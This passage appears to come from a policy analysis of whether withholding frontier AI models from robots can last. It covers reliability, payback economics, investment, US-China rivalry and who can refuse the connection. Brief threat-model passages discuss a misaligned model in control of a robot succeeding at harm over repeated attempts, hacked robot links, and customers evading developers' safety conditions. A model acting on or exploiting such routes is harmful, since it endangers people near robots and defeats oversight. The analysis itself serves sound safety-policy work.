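The count should include cars steered by a VLA, even if people wouldn't call them robots. The Chinese carmaker Li Auto began delivering cars with what it calls a VLA driver model in August 2025 and began sending the software to customers' existing cars the next month. Its competitor XPeng announced a second-generation VLA in November 2025.

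It wouldn't take many such cars to outnumber the humanoids. Counterpoint's humanoid figures, 16,000 for 2025 and 38,000 for the first nine months of 2026, total 54,000. Li Auto delivered roughly 400,000 cars in 2025, so if about one in seven had the VLA, they would outnumber the world's humanoids from those 21 months. That is a low threshold, even allowing for cars without the more powerful computer the VLA needs and for owners who may never switch it on.

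These cars are weaker evidence than their number suggests, for two reasons. First, a driver supervises a Li Auto on a motorway, while a warehouse robot at night may have nobody watching it. Second, a system called a VLA isn't necessarily built from a language model. XPeng's second-generation VLA turns camera images into driving commands without an intermediate step in language, and a carmaker can train such a system largely on driving data.

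If these cars count, most people who have trusted their safety to a vision-language-action model (VLA) did so in a car, probably without having heard the term.

### How much of the second premise holds

The first half of the second premise is true in that such robots exist and customers use them. Telexistence's robots run on VLAs in shops, and Galbot sells humanoids and develops VLAs for them. The most reliable figure is Amazon's 500 robots, but Amazon builds them for its own use, so they don't show that such robots are sold.

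Excluding the cars, the number of robots is modest. Based on Counterpoint's shares, makers shipped about 8,100 humanoids for service, manufacturing and logistics in the first half of 2026. Some are in pilots, some have remote operators and some run on older software, so the number that meets every condition could be anywhere from several hundred to several thousand. Standalone robot arms would raise that number, perhaps by a lot, because an arm is cheaper than a humanoid and a VLA can control either.

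The premise is much weaker for frontier models themselves. Their best results come from experiments and benchmarks, and there is no public evidence that a frontier model directs the robots in any large commercial fleet. A rule covering only frontier models would therefore have very little effect on today's robot customers, but one that also covered descendants would apply to robots in Chinese factories, to those in Amazon's warehouses if FAR-1 counts as a descendant, and, depending on the rule's wording, to many private cars.

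These numbers are growing quickly. Humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 were nearly four times those of a year earlier. TechRepublic and IDC report forecasts of about half a million humanoids in 2030 alone, half as many robots as Amazon accumulated in more than a decade. These forecasts deserve some suspicion because firms that sell market research benefit from growing markets.

The number of robots controlled by frontier models could rise without any new sales, because many humanoids now in laboratories and on stages already have the cameras, arms and pretrained controller that such a model would need.

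## Whether unreliable robots make a policy unnecessary

Part of the second premise is that unreliability will not keep customers away from robots for long. One objection is that it will, and that this makes a policy unnecessary. Nobody gives important work to a machine that fails half the time, so the machine never gets near anything it could badly damage. Its unreliability then has the same effect as actuator withholding, with no need for inspectors or for a ban by a government or laboratory.

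Robots fail at roughly 88% of household tasks, according to Stanford University's AI Index, as reported in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026). In December, *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) still presented towel folding as a newsworthy advance.

### Fourteen tasks

A single failure rate hides large differences between tasks. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, February 2026), a survey for the research group Epoch AI, graded 14 tasks by how close robots had come to doing them commercially. Each grade reflects the best robot available, whether humanoid, arm or drone, excluding machines that follow a script or a remote operator.

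| Grade | Meaning | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Demonstrations cover only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have some of the skills, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects precisely, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
| Validated in lab | Robots have most of the skills and are reasonably reliable | Sorting packages on a conveyor belt, folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom |
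| Pilot deployment | Robots do the task for real in a limited area or scope | Carrying a person through a building, delivering food |
| Production deployment | Robots do the task commercially and have proven their value | Picking and placing varied items, manoeuvring underwater |

Robots did best at navigation, because a robot can be 10 centimetres off course when crossing a room but not when reaching for a glass. They also did well at picking goods in warehouses, which owners can arrange to suit the robots. Rivière and Denain estimate from interviews with roboticists that warehouse picking succeeds more than 99% of the time.

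They concluded that the main bottleneck is transfer, meaning success with objects, places or tasks outside the robot's training. A robot from Physical Intelligence, for example, opened a lockbox and a door with a key. But it turned the key to the right angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had practised on those locks, and the company didn't show it opening any others. Speed was a smaller problem, because a robot that works at a quarter of human speed for 20 hours a day still does five hours' worth of human work.

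The survey's distinction between simple and harder jobs supports the objection more than its failure rates do. Robots already did simple jobs commercially, using purpose-built systems that worked well. Developers used robot foundation models for the harder jobs, and the results weren't reliable enough for widespread sale. So in February, most of the robots that customers could trust weren't the kind that a withholding policy is about. DYNA Robotics, which trains its own robot model, was probably an exception. Its robots folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, with a quality acceptance rate of 99%.

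### Thirty unfamiliar homes

In September 2026, Figure tested whether its humanoids could do chores in unfamiliar homes. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had the robots tidy a living room, make a bed and fold towels using a new model, Helix 2.5. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* explains that Figure had trained the model on all three chores elsewhere, and that only the homes, toys, towels and bedding were new. Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, announced that the robots were working "without any new training", which is true only in the sense that Figure had not trained the model in these homes.

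爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that Figure's robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, under strict scoring. To pass the tidying test, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys. It got no credit for part of a chore, and any safety intervention by a person counted as a failure. A version trained on the same chore recordings, but without Index, Figure's large collection of human-behaviour data, had a 9% success rate. Figure ran the test itself, but the evaluation was blind and both versions started from the same conditions, so the comparison is fairly convincing.

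A household robot that fails at 44% of its chores is hard to sell, which supports the objection. But the sixfold improvement came from one ingredient, recorded human experience, and Figure can collect more of it. Index grows by about 35 minutes of recordings every second, as much as 2,100 people would produce recording around the clock.

Helix 02, the previous version, started from a pretrained vision-language model. Helix 2.5 started from random parameters and got its general training from Index alone. So one of the clearest publicly reported gains in transfer came from a model that, like Amazon's DeepFleet, would not be covered by a rule on language models and models derived from them.

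### Many steps in a row

A robot that completes 56% of its chores may be much better than that at each part of them. Suppose a job has $n$ steps, each step succeeds with probability $p$ whatever happened in the others, and one failure ruins the job. The whole job then succeeds with probability

$$P = p^n.$$

For ten steps at 95% each, this gives $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$. At 99% each, it gives $0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$.

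Longer jobs are much harder. Ngo (2026) describes a four-minute demonstration in *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task*, in which a robot running Helix 02 unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in 61 actions. If each action succeeded 95% of the time, a run like this would succeed about 4% of the time. At 99% per action, it would succeed about 54% of the time, and succeeding nine times in ten would require about 99.8%. A video of one complete run is therefore little evidence of reliability. Newman (2026) warns in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that viewers may be watching the one success in 100 attempts.

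The formula can also be used in reverse to estimate how reliably Helix 2.5 handled each toy. Suppose its success rate at tidying a room of 14 toys matched its average across the three chores, which was 56% with Index and 9% without. Then it handled each toy correctly about 96% of the time with Index and 84% without. A gain of 12 percentage points per toy therefore made the robot about six times as likely to tidy the whole room, and another three points would raise its success rate for the room to about 87%. A robot can fail at a long job almost every time until shortly before it becomes good at it, so a policymaker who watches only completed jobs will get little warning.

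The formula underestimates the success rate when the robot can try again. If the robot notices every failed step and gets one more attempt with the same odds, its success rate per step rises from 95% to 99.75%, and it completes the ten-step job more than 97% of the time. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a Helix 2.5 robot that missed the last item in a room, then approached it from another angle. Trying again can't fix a broken plate, and Rivière and Denain consider cooking especially hard partly because timing mistakes can't be undone.

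### Brooks on touch

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has built humanoid robots since 1992. He thinks no amount of recordings of people at work will give robots skilled hands. *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, his essay on the problem, compares it with speech recognition. Learning from large amounts of data worked for speech partly because engineers first processed the sound with methods from telephone research, which had established what listeners need to understand speech. For touch, he told Fortune (2026), "we do not have such a tradition". The human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, and a video records where the fingers go but not how hard they press.

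The hardware is also behind. Newman notes that some companies have put thousands of touch sensors into a robotic fingertip, but none has made sensors that small that survive heavy use.

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) repeated his prediction that the dexterity of deployable robots "will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". In July, he wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that nobody had demonstrated, even in a laboratory, a robot that could find its way around just about any American home. He called the existing videos "humanoid theater", filmed on sets with wide walkways and no people around. Figure's test two months later partly answers this complaint because it used real homes. But testing in 30 homes in one region doesn't show that a robot can find its way around just about any home, and the robots still failed often.

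Brooks's argument about touch is plausible for jobs such as finding a key in a pocket, but it may not support the objection, because his prediction could come true even if useful robots were common. He expects that robots' dexterity may "improve markedly" within ten years and still be pathetic beside a human hand. Many customers don't need human dexterity. His former company, Rethink Robotics, sold thousands of robots to factories, and the grippers it made for them had two parallel fingers or suction cups.

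Part of his evidence is also out of date. In 2025, he cited a set of 15 household challenges by Benjie Holson, a colleague at Robust.AI, as examples of what robots couldn't do. Holson expected the hardest ones to take a year or more. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, Holson says that Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 within about three months. Its robots used a key and spread peanut butter without force sensors. A wrist camera can show how the rubber fingertips and the bread deform, and the model can infer the force from that. Holson now thinks home robots are at least six years away, down from his earlier estimate of at least 15.

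Rivière and Denain put the average success rate on these tasks at around 52%, so "completed" overstates how reliably the robots do them. Holson says that a different table, lighting or sock might make the robot fail, and that each step towards generality seems to need about ten times as much data.

Physical Intelligence considers generalisation a bigger challenge than dexterity. If that is correct, more of the data that firms already collect may remove much of the unreliability, as it did for Helix 2.5. But if Brooks is right, progress will stall at jobs that depend on touch until somebody builds better hands and records touch data from them.

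### Remote helpers and forgiving workplaces

A company can also sell an unreliable robot if people deal with its failures. Amazon's Vulcan, an arm that picks and stows goods, calls for a person when it can't handle an item. Brooks observes that food-delivery robots always have a remote operator who can take over, and that companies planning to put humanoid robots in customers' homes all plan to use teleoperation.

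The cost of remote help falls quickly as robots improve. Suppose a robot does 100 jobs an hour and a remote helper needs two minutes to fix each failure. At 95% success, the robot needs ten minutes of help an hour, so one helper can cover at most six robots. At 99%, one helper can cover up to 30. The customer may hardly notice the difference between a robot with this help and one that never fails.

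This works only if the robots fail at different times. On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's driverless taxis can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, the requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked junctions. Waymo then began updating its cars to act more decisively in a power cut. Brooks reads this as removing a safety feature because the company didn't have enough people to support it. The change is a small example of how approval withholding can weaken as a fleet grows, although Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution for its early service.

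Remote help also makes it much easier to connect a frontier model to a robot, which a withholding policy is meant to prevent. A robot designed for remote help already sends its camera images to someone elsewhere and accepts commands in return, and a frontier model could use the same link.

Some workplaces can tolerate failures without remote help. Figure's humanoid sorted packages for an hour with a claimed accuracy of 95%. A warehouse can send a misplaced package around again, while a household would soon get rid of a robot that dropped one plate in 20. A fixed workplace also makes the task easier. GPT-6 Astra failed every time it tried to insert a plug on a real robot, yet the battery maker CATL claims 99% reliability for humanoids that insert connectors into its battery packs. The claim that unreliability won't deter customers therefore already looks right for some warehouses and commercial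 laundries, but it is still a prediction for homes.

### Incapacity is not a policy

Unreliability reduces the danger for now by limiting the number of general-purpose robots and keeping most of them out of kitchens and hospital wards. But unlike a policy, this protection ends when the models improve, and nobody controls when that happens. Any company with enough data may find a way to make robots reliable.

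The slow spread of hardware offers some reassurance. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks recalls a 1987 talk about a car that drove itself on a motorway near Munich, and notes that robotaxis are still a tiny share of the cars in San Francisco. Software can spread faster because copies cost nothing "if the machines already exist", though he thinks even software typically takes 20 years or more. Tens of thousands of humanoids already exist and could be given better models, so the slow spread of hardware is less reassuring about new models than about new robots.

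People may also lower their standards. Holson suspects that robot companies plan to make their machines so valuable that society will tolerate the danger, as it does with cars. Unreliability would then stop being a barrier even if the robots were no safer.

Commercial reliability is in any case a poor measure of how much harm a robot can do. A product has to work nearly every time, while a misaligned model in control of a robot might need to succeed only once. If a harmful action has a 10% chance of success and the robot can make 20 independent attempts before anyone stops it, the chance that at least one succeeds is

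$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88.$$

Many harmful actions also require little skill. Turning on a gas burner is easier than cooking on it, and pushing someone on a staircase is easier than helping them climb it.

Some robots are dangerous because they fail. Holson explains that a humanoid about to fall has to swing a leg forward very fast, with enough energy to hurt someone nearby. An emergency stop may not help, since cutting the power to a balancing robot can make it fall on the person who pressed the button. These risks already exist in laboratories and pilot projects, where people work beside robots that are too unreliable to sell.

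## Why companies make the connection

Some companies already connect general models to robots because they benefit from doing so. Rivière and Denain report that Figure has linked its humanoids to OpenAI's models to help the robots work out what needs doing and how much of a job is done. Elon Musk, whose companies make both the Grok models and the Optimus humanoid, has described Grok as the future director of Optimus. The third premise of the erosion argument is that firms in general gain from such connections.

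### When a robot pays for itself

A warehouse owner who considers buying a robot will want to know its payback time, the number of years it takes to earn back its price:

$$T = \frac{P}{V - U}, \qquad V = h\,s\,w$$

Here $P$ is the price, $V$ is the value of a year's work, and $U$ is the yearly upkeep. The value is $V = hsw$, where $h$ is the number of hours the robot works in a year, $s$ is its speed relative to a person's, and $w$ is what that person costs per hour.

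The following numbers are assumptions, chosen to be plausible. A robot costs $70,000 and works 20 hours a day for 300 days a year, or 6,000 hours. It works at 30% of human speed and replaces labour that costs $25 an hour, so a year's work is worth 6,000 × 0.3 × $25 = $45,000. Upkeep costs $10,000 a year, which leaves $35,000, so the robot pays for itself in two years.

The result depends heavily on speed:

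| Speed compared with a person | Value of a year's work | Left after upkeep | Payback time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $90,000 | $80,000 | 10.5 months |
| 30% | $45,000 | $35,000 | 2 years |
| 20% | $30,000 | $20,000 | 3.5 years |
| 10% | $15,000 | $5,000 | 14 years |
| 6.7% | $10,000 | Nothing | Never |

Rivière and Denain found that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people. At these assumed costs, a robot three times slower would pay for itself in 21 months, while one ten times slower would probably wear out first. DYNA Robotics' napkin-folding robot, which works at about 60% of human speed, would be an excellent purchase.

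A low price can make up for a slow robot. Unitree's G1 costs $13,500, so even at 10% of human speed it would pay for itself in 2.7 years, if it could do the work at all. But unreliability quickly makes a robot a poor investment. If the $70,000 robot needs ten minutes of human help per hour, as in the earlier example of a robot with a 95% success rate, the help costs $25,000 a year and the payback time rises from two years to seven.

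The argument so far also applies to robots without language models. A general model adds value mainly by letting the robot do more kinds of work. Suppose the warehouse has only 2,000 hours a year of the one job engineers have programmed the robot to do. At 30% of human speed, that work is worth $15,000 a year, and the payback time is 14 years. If a model lets the same robot do different jobs for the other 4,000 hours, the payback time falls back to two years.

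But specialised machines are often faster. If the programmed robot did its single job at full human speed, its 2,000 hours of work would be worth $50,000, and it would pay for itself slightly sooner than the general one. Saving labour is therefore a reason to choose general models only where the work varies too much for a fast specialised machine.

Customers can also leave the risk to the robot maker. Apptronik's plan to supply GXO with up to 1,000 Apollo humanoids uses a service model, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). Trials begin in 2027, and the four-year rollout goes ahead only if the robots meet agreed targets for productivity, safety and operations. Under such a contract the maker probably bears much of the cost of a slow robot, so Apptronik has a strong reason to use whatever AI model makes Apollo quicker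 or more versatile.

### Data from working robots

Robots doing paid work also produce recordings that can train the next model. The Physical AI Safety Institute describes the bet behind much of the investment in robotics as a "data flywheel", in which deployed robots supply data, the data improves the model, and the better model lets companies deploy more robots.

If the 500 Amazon robots that run FAR-1 work 20 hours a day, they can record 10,000 hours of activity daily, as much as Black and colleagues collected for π0 in total. A competitor that keeps general models off its robots until it considers them safe would start later and with less data. That disadvantage might grow with time, unlike the loss of a year's labour savings, which would stay fixed.

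Hours are a poor measure of the data's value, though. Most of Amazon's recordings would show similar picks in similar buildings, and a model learns little from the thousandth successful grasp of the same box. Physical Intelligence trained π0.5 on data from only about 104 homes, and in unfamiliar homes it performed nearly as well as a model trained in those homes. This suggests that a newcomer with varied data could catch up without a large fleet. Figure's Index records people, so it needs no deployed robots.

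Robot data may not sell if nobody has planned a use for it. *China's Overhyped Embodied AI Sector* (Ding, 2026) summarises an investigation by the Chinese outlet LatePost into centres that buy robots, record them at work and try to sell the recordings to robot companies. Visitors found idle robots and unsold data. One centre had spent 80 million yuan on robots and resold some to schools. Recordings of robots doing real jobs for paying customers are probably more valuable, but the idle centres suggest that a shortage of robot data isn't always what limits progress.

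The data incentive can also discourage a robot maker from connecting a frontier model. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the robot maker sends its robots' camera images to a company that may later compete with it. A robot maker that believes in the data flywheel would rather train its own vision-language-action model and keep the recordings.

### What investors are paying for

According to the Physical AI Safety Institute, companies had raised over $18.7 billion by mid-2026 to build general-purpose robots and the models that run them. About $7.9 billion went to companies that mainly develop models and $10.8 billion to makers of humanoids. The institute put dedicated funding for the safety of these models at roughly zero, though it was itself raising money for such work.

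Investors have since put more money into robot companies. SoftBank led a $500 million round that valued Agile Robots, a Munich company that planned to make about 2,000 humanoids in 2026, at $8.5 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *SoftBank leads $500M round valuing Agile Robots at $8.5B*). AgiBot reportedly raised billions of yuan in a December round that valued it at more than $9 billion (TechNode, 2026, *AgiBot reportedly raises billions of yuan at valuation above $9 billion*). Agility Robotics is going public through a $2.5 billion merger with a listed investment company, whose shareholders approved the deal on November 2 (Le Fil Robotique, 2026, *Les actionnaires de Churchill Capital XI approuvent la SPAC*). The mid-2026 valuations below come from the Physical AI Safety Institute.

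| Company | Valuation | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Figure | $39 billion | Mid-2026 |
| Skild AI | $14 billion | Mid-2026 |
| 1X | About $10 billion | Mid-2026 |
| AgiBot | Over $9 billion | December 2026 |
| Agile Robots | $8.5 billion | November 2026 |
| NEURA Robotics | About $7 billion | Mid-2026 |
| Physical Intelligence | $5.6 billion | Mid-2026 |

AgiBot has shipped far more humanoids than Figure, but investors valued Figure at more than four times as much. They seem to be paying for a general-purpose robot that Figure might build, since its sales so far could not justify that valuation.

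If investors expect a mature company to be worth 20 times its yearly profit, Figure would need to earn roughly $2 billion a year to justify its valuation. At an assumed profit of $10,000 per robot, it would have to sell about 195,000 robots a year, around five times as many humanoids as all makers shipped in the first nine months of 2026. Figure can't sell that many robots if they only do one job behind a fence.

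Investment also lets companies connect models to robots before doing so is profitable. *Physical AI in 2026* (2026), a blog post by Entagl, which sells AI agents, cites Bank of America and IDC figures of about $4.3 billion for investment in humanoids in 2025 and roughly $440 million for sales. With about ten dollars of investment for each dollar of sales, a maker can lease robots at a loss for years and doesn't have to satisfy the payback formula until the money runs out.

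### If models keep getting cheaper

Frontier models are still too expensive for most robot work, but this may not last. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. Take a robot task that now costs $16 in model fees, which is within the range of the tests described earlier. If Epoch AI's rate applied, the cost after $t$ years would be

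$$C(t) = \frac{\$16}{13^{\,t}},$$

or $1.23 after one year and about 9.5 cents after two.

The assumed $70,000 robot earns $5.83 an hour after upkeep, so one task costing $16 uses up about two and three-quarter hours of its earnings. The same task would use up 13 minutes of earnings after one year and about one minute of earnings after two. By then a company could afford a frontier model for occasional decisions, such as what to do with a burst carton, though perhaps not for every grasp.

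The rate may not carry over to robots. Epoch AI's estimate is for a fixed score, which developers can reach more cheaply each year with smaller models. But GPT-6.2 Astra still fails more than half of its attempts on the Ember-0 test, so a robot owner will want a better model, and the newest models cost much more than those that match an old result. It is also unclear whether small models will keep up at judging distances and grasps as they have at answering questions in text.

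Cheaper tokens don't make a robot faster either. If an arm takes half an hour to put a block in a bowl, that time costs $2.92 in lost earnings at the rate assumed for the robot, even if the model is free. On the standard arm tasks that Anthropic tested in July, a VLA did better without a general model supervising it, so the supervisor would not have been worth using even if it were free.

### Rivalry between China and the United States

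Governments want capable robots for their own reasons, and China's large lead in humanoids has made other countries anxious. ABC News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026) cites a Barclays estimate that China accounted for around 85% of humanoid deployments in 2025. Entagl cites the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, which puts China's share of shipments at about 90% and that of American firms at less than 5%.

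Beijing is investing billions of dollars in humanoid robots to raise productivity as China's workforce shrinks, according to *Chinese robots have captivated the world* (2026), a CNN report that ChinaTechNews republished. This is the labour incentive on a national scale, but a government can wait much longer than a warehouse owner to recover its investment.

The Chinese state is also a customer. China Money Network's *China’s Push for Humanoid Robots Faces Demand Challenges* (2026) reports that state-owned enterprises have been major buyers, particularly for critical facilities such as power plants and data centres. Domain withholding would probably cover such facilities, so state demand may weaken even the form of the safeguard that burdens ordinary companies least. The effect depends largely on whether these robots only patrol and inspect or also operate equipment.

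The United States has responded mainly by restricting imports. On July 28, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must authorise most electronic devices before companies can sell them in the country, barred new models of foreign-made mobile robots, including humanoids and four-legged machines. According to the FCC (2026), security agencies had warned that hostile parties could use the machines to spy on Americans or could "remotely commandeer the robots". The ban doesn't apply to models the FCC had already authorised or to the federal government's own purchases, and the Department of War can exempt devices it considers safe. The rule doesn't name a country, but *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says it is widely understood to target China.

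In October, President Trump declared that imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security. His proclamation sets no tariffs for now, according to *Robot imports 'threaten to impair the national security', Trump says* (Stan, 2026). It orders trade talks, with an update due within 180 days, and allows tariffs or quotas if the talks fail.

None of these measures limits which model may control a robot. The FCC could still authorise an American humanoid that runs on the strongest model available, while a new Chinese humanoid with hand-written software would need an exemption. A Morningstar analyst told the Associated Press that the ban protects American developers from price competition but won't materially slow China. If he is right, American companies can develop general-purpose robots in a protected market, and Chinese companies still have a large market at home.

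American policy pushes less consistently than this might suggest. Researchers and industry were still asking for a cohesive national strategy in September, according to Robohub's *Robotics roadmaps from around the world spotlight of the month* (2026). Most of the public money it describes is military. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems for 2026 and $53.6 billion, including drones, for 2027. A military seeking this much money for autonomy is unlikely to support a general rule against connecting AI to machines, although it may well want strict rules for its rivals' machines.

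### Two firms, one decision

Suppose two firms sell similar warehouse robots, and each must decide whether to connect a frontier model. The table gives invented figures for their yearly profits, in millions of dollars.

| | Firm B withholds | Firm B connects |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A withholds** | A earns 4, B earns 4 | A earns 1, B earns 6 |
| **Firm A connects** | A earns 6, B earns 1 | A earns 2, B earns 2 |

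If B withholds, A can raise its profit from 4 to 6 by connecting, because its robots do more jobs and it takes customers from B. If B connects, A can raise its profit from 1 to 2 by connecting too. B faces the same choice, so each company gains by connecting whatever the other does. Both connect and earn 2 each, though they would have earned 4 each if both had withheld. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

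The outcome changes if a firm that connects has to pay for accidents. Suppose a connected fleet has a 1% chance each year of an accident that costs its owner $200 million, for an expected cost of $2 million a year. That equals A's gain from connecting if B withholds and exceeds it if B connects. Above $2 million, withholding is better in both cases. Between $1 million and $2 million, a firm gains by connecting only if the other doesn't, so one robot maker might take the risk while its competitor markets itself as the cautious one.

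Penalties that fall on the whole industry are less effective. An accident at one firm might scare away customers of both. Suppose each firm's decision to connect costs both firms an expected $0.5 million a year. When both connect, each now earns $1 million, but a firm that withheld alone would earn only $0.5 million. A shared penalty of this size therefore reduces both firms' earnings without changing either firm's decision. It would have to cost each firm more than $2 million per connection to make withholding the better choice whatever the other firm does.

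The table therefore holds only if liability is small, any shared penalty is small or absent, and the firms can't make a binding agreement to withhold, which competition law might discourage anyway. Customers must also prefer the connected robot, and they wouldn't yet, because it takes half an hour per block.

The table also assumes that the firms end up dividing the same customers at lower profits, which is the only reason they regret connecting. If connected robots instead opened up a much larger market, both firms might earn 8, and neither would want an agreement to withhold. That possibility is more worrying because the people an accident might injure would still bear a risk, which the table leaves out.

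### Robots without buyers

The strongest evidence against the third premise is that many customers still don't want the robots. CNN reported that Ai Lin, an entrepreneur in Hangzhou, paid $30,000 for his first humanoid and rents it out for 3,000 yuan ($443) a day. He called today's robots "oversized toys" because they can't work on their own. Even so, his robot earns back its price in 68 rental days, before expenses, while the assumed warehouse robot produces only $150 worth of work in a 20-hour day. A company that sells robots for trade fairs and marriage proposals can do well without a frontier model.

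Industrial work is a much smaller market for robots than research. Ding reports that Unitree got over 70% of its 2025 revenue from research and less than 10% from industrial uses, and that half of the industrial revenue came from corporate tours. An executive at another company said that anyone who makes a robot can sell at least 500, because 500 competitors will buy one to study. LatePost's reporters watched a robot in a bearing factory take 70 seconds to move one bearing from a tray to a bin. They concluded that it would be useless there even if it were ten times faster.

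Some existing demand for robots is circular. A local state-owned company may invest in a robot maker, set up a data centre with it and then buy robots for the centre, which raises the maker's revenue. In one Chinese firm's prospectus, four of the five largest customers were local governments or state-linked companies. Another robot maker wanted to go public, and auditors told it to exclude some sales to related parties.

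*China urges pragmatism over hype in rapidly expanding humanoid robotics market* (Cheng, 2026) reports that on August 28, 2026, a spokesperson for the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, warned the robotics sector against blindly following trends. China had over 140 humanoid makers and 330 models in 2025, and China Money Network reports concerns about a bubble. *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1* (Li, 2026) argues that mass production has grown faster than proven demand, and that the next test is whether the robots work reliably and cheaply enough.

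Orders are more encouraging. *China's Humanoid Robot Boom Moves to Mass Production* (2026) reports that UBTECH announced 13,300 advance orders for its U1 companion robots, about 12 times the number of full-size humanoids it sold in 2025. *London robotics startup Humanoid raises $152M Series A* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the start-up claims 34,000. But customers can often cancel advance orders, and a company may abandon even a working system, as Amazon did with Blue Jay.

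If the bubble bursts, investors will have less patience for robots that lose money, and many small makers may disappear. Robots would then spread more slowly, and fewer firms would have to agree on a rule, but the remaining firms wouldn't necessarily become more cautious about models. Executives quoted in *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* (2026) complain that the machines struggle when a task departs from its programmed routine. General models could fix this weakness, so a company with many unsold humanoids would have even more reason to try one.

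Fear of liability also holds some firms back, but its effect is hard to measure because companies seldom announce products they decided not to launch. Google DeepMind tells customers to keep its planning model out of safety-critical settings, GXO has made its rollout depend on safety targets, and Amazon's Vulcan works in an area without people. Each choice reduces the chance of a lawsuit, though each may have engineering reasons too. These choices limit where and how the robots work, but companies can still use general models.

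Robot companies also gain far more from the connection than model developers do. A robot start-up may not survive without a general model, but a frontier developer could turn away all of today's robot customers with little effect on its finances. If all 38,000 humanoids shipped in the first nine months of 2026 worked 6,000 hours a year and their owners paid $1 an hour for a frontier model, the model developers would share about $228 million a year, a small sum for companies that spend billions on data centres.

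## Who is able to refuse the connection

For most of the history of robotics, engineers who disliked the idea of putting an AI model in a robot could leave the work undone. Isola, who works at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued on September 7, 2026, four days after the release of GPT-6 Astra, that this may be about to change. If he is right, many more people will be able to connect a model to a robot, which would support the fourth premise of the erosion argument, that no party able to refuse the connection can refuse it for everyone.

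### From engineering project to permission

Most robots that use AI run a model on their own computer. Developers customise that model for each type of robot, which takes substantial effort and requires choosing among several immature techniques. A robot therefore gets an AI model only if somebody starts a project to add one, and a company can keep AI off its machines by not starting one.

Isola argues that a model in the cloud removes most of this work, because nobody has to tune it to a particular robot and the servers that run it already exist. The robot needs no new sensors, actuators or processors. At most, it needs a software update that opens its API (application programming interface), the commands other programs use to read its sensors and operate its actuators. A car might then be as easy to control as a factory arm.

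Isola concludes that AI could spread through existing robots much faster than people have expected. For a policy of withholding, the more important consequence is that the decision to connect AI to a robot passes from engineers to whoever can give a program access to it, perhaps a site manager or a householder. Isola adds in a note that the link could also be vulnerable to hacks, so a program might gain access without anyone's permission.

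A larger number of deciders makes unanimous refusal much less likely. Suppose five robot makers decide independently, and each has a 90% chance of refusing. The chance that all five refuse is

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59.$$

Now suppose the decision belongs to the owners of the 38,000 humanoids shipped in the first nine months of 2026, and that for each robot the chance of refusal is 99.9%. The chance that all of them refuse is

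$$0.999^{38{,}000} \approx 3 \times 10^{-17},$$

which is zero for practical purposes. But on average only 38 robots would be connected. If the worry is that a misaligned model might control a large part of the world's robots, 38 is a very good result. If a single robot in the wrong building is enough to cause a disaster, it isn't.

Isola acknowledges that cloud models are slow and may be less reliable than established robot software, though he suspects developers will overcome both limits. Because the models are slow, his argument currently applies only to stationary arms and robots with a pretrained controller. Berman and colleagues note that such controllers are widely available for most commercial four-legged robots, so someone else has often already done the difficult engineering.

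Unreliable networks also mean that some engineers can still refuse to connect a model to a robot. Anthropic requires dangerous equipment to stop or hold a safe state when it loses its connection to the company's services. An arm can usually just stop, but a humanoid has to keep its balance, which takes software on the robot itself that engineers still have to build.

The most serious limit is that an owner can't grant access to an API that the maker hasn't opened. However, many makers let people steer a robot from a phone or computer, and models can now operate software through its screen. A model that tapped "go to the kitchen" in the robot's app would be slow and clumsy, but it would not need the maker's API. To block this, the maker would have to distinguish the model's taps from the owner's.

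### Model developers

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can close a customer's account, block requests that look like robot control, or train the model to decline them. It also gives up little revenue by refusing robot customers. Developers are therefore the obvious candidates to refuse, but none of the three leading ones refuses robot customers as a general rule.

Anthropic comes closest to treating robots as a special case. Its requirements for physical actions apply to hardware that can move through spaces people use, strike or crush someone, release dangerous energy or materials, act on the human body, control safety systems or run industrial processes. That covers most commercial robots. A year earlier, Anthropic's *Usage Policy update* (2025) listed high-risk uses such as legal, financial and employment advice. The company has therefore considered physical uses of its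 models and decided to permit them under conditions.

These conditions also apply to customers who reach Claude through a cloud provider or an authorised reseller, so customers can't avoid them by changing seller. Anthropic can monitor what customers send to the model and what they get back, but it can't easily check that they meet the conditions. A picture from a gripper's camera may show the carton, but it doesn't show whether a qualified person is standing by the stop button. A dishonest customer could describe a real arm as a simulated one. Anthropic may also agree different restrictions with some government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate.

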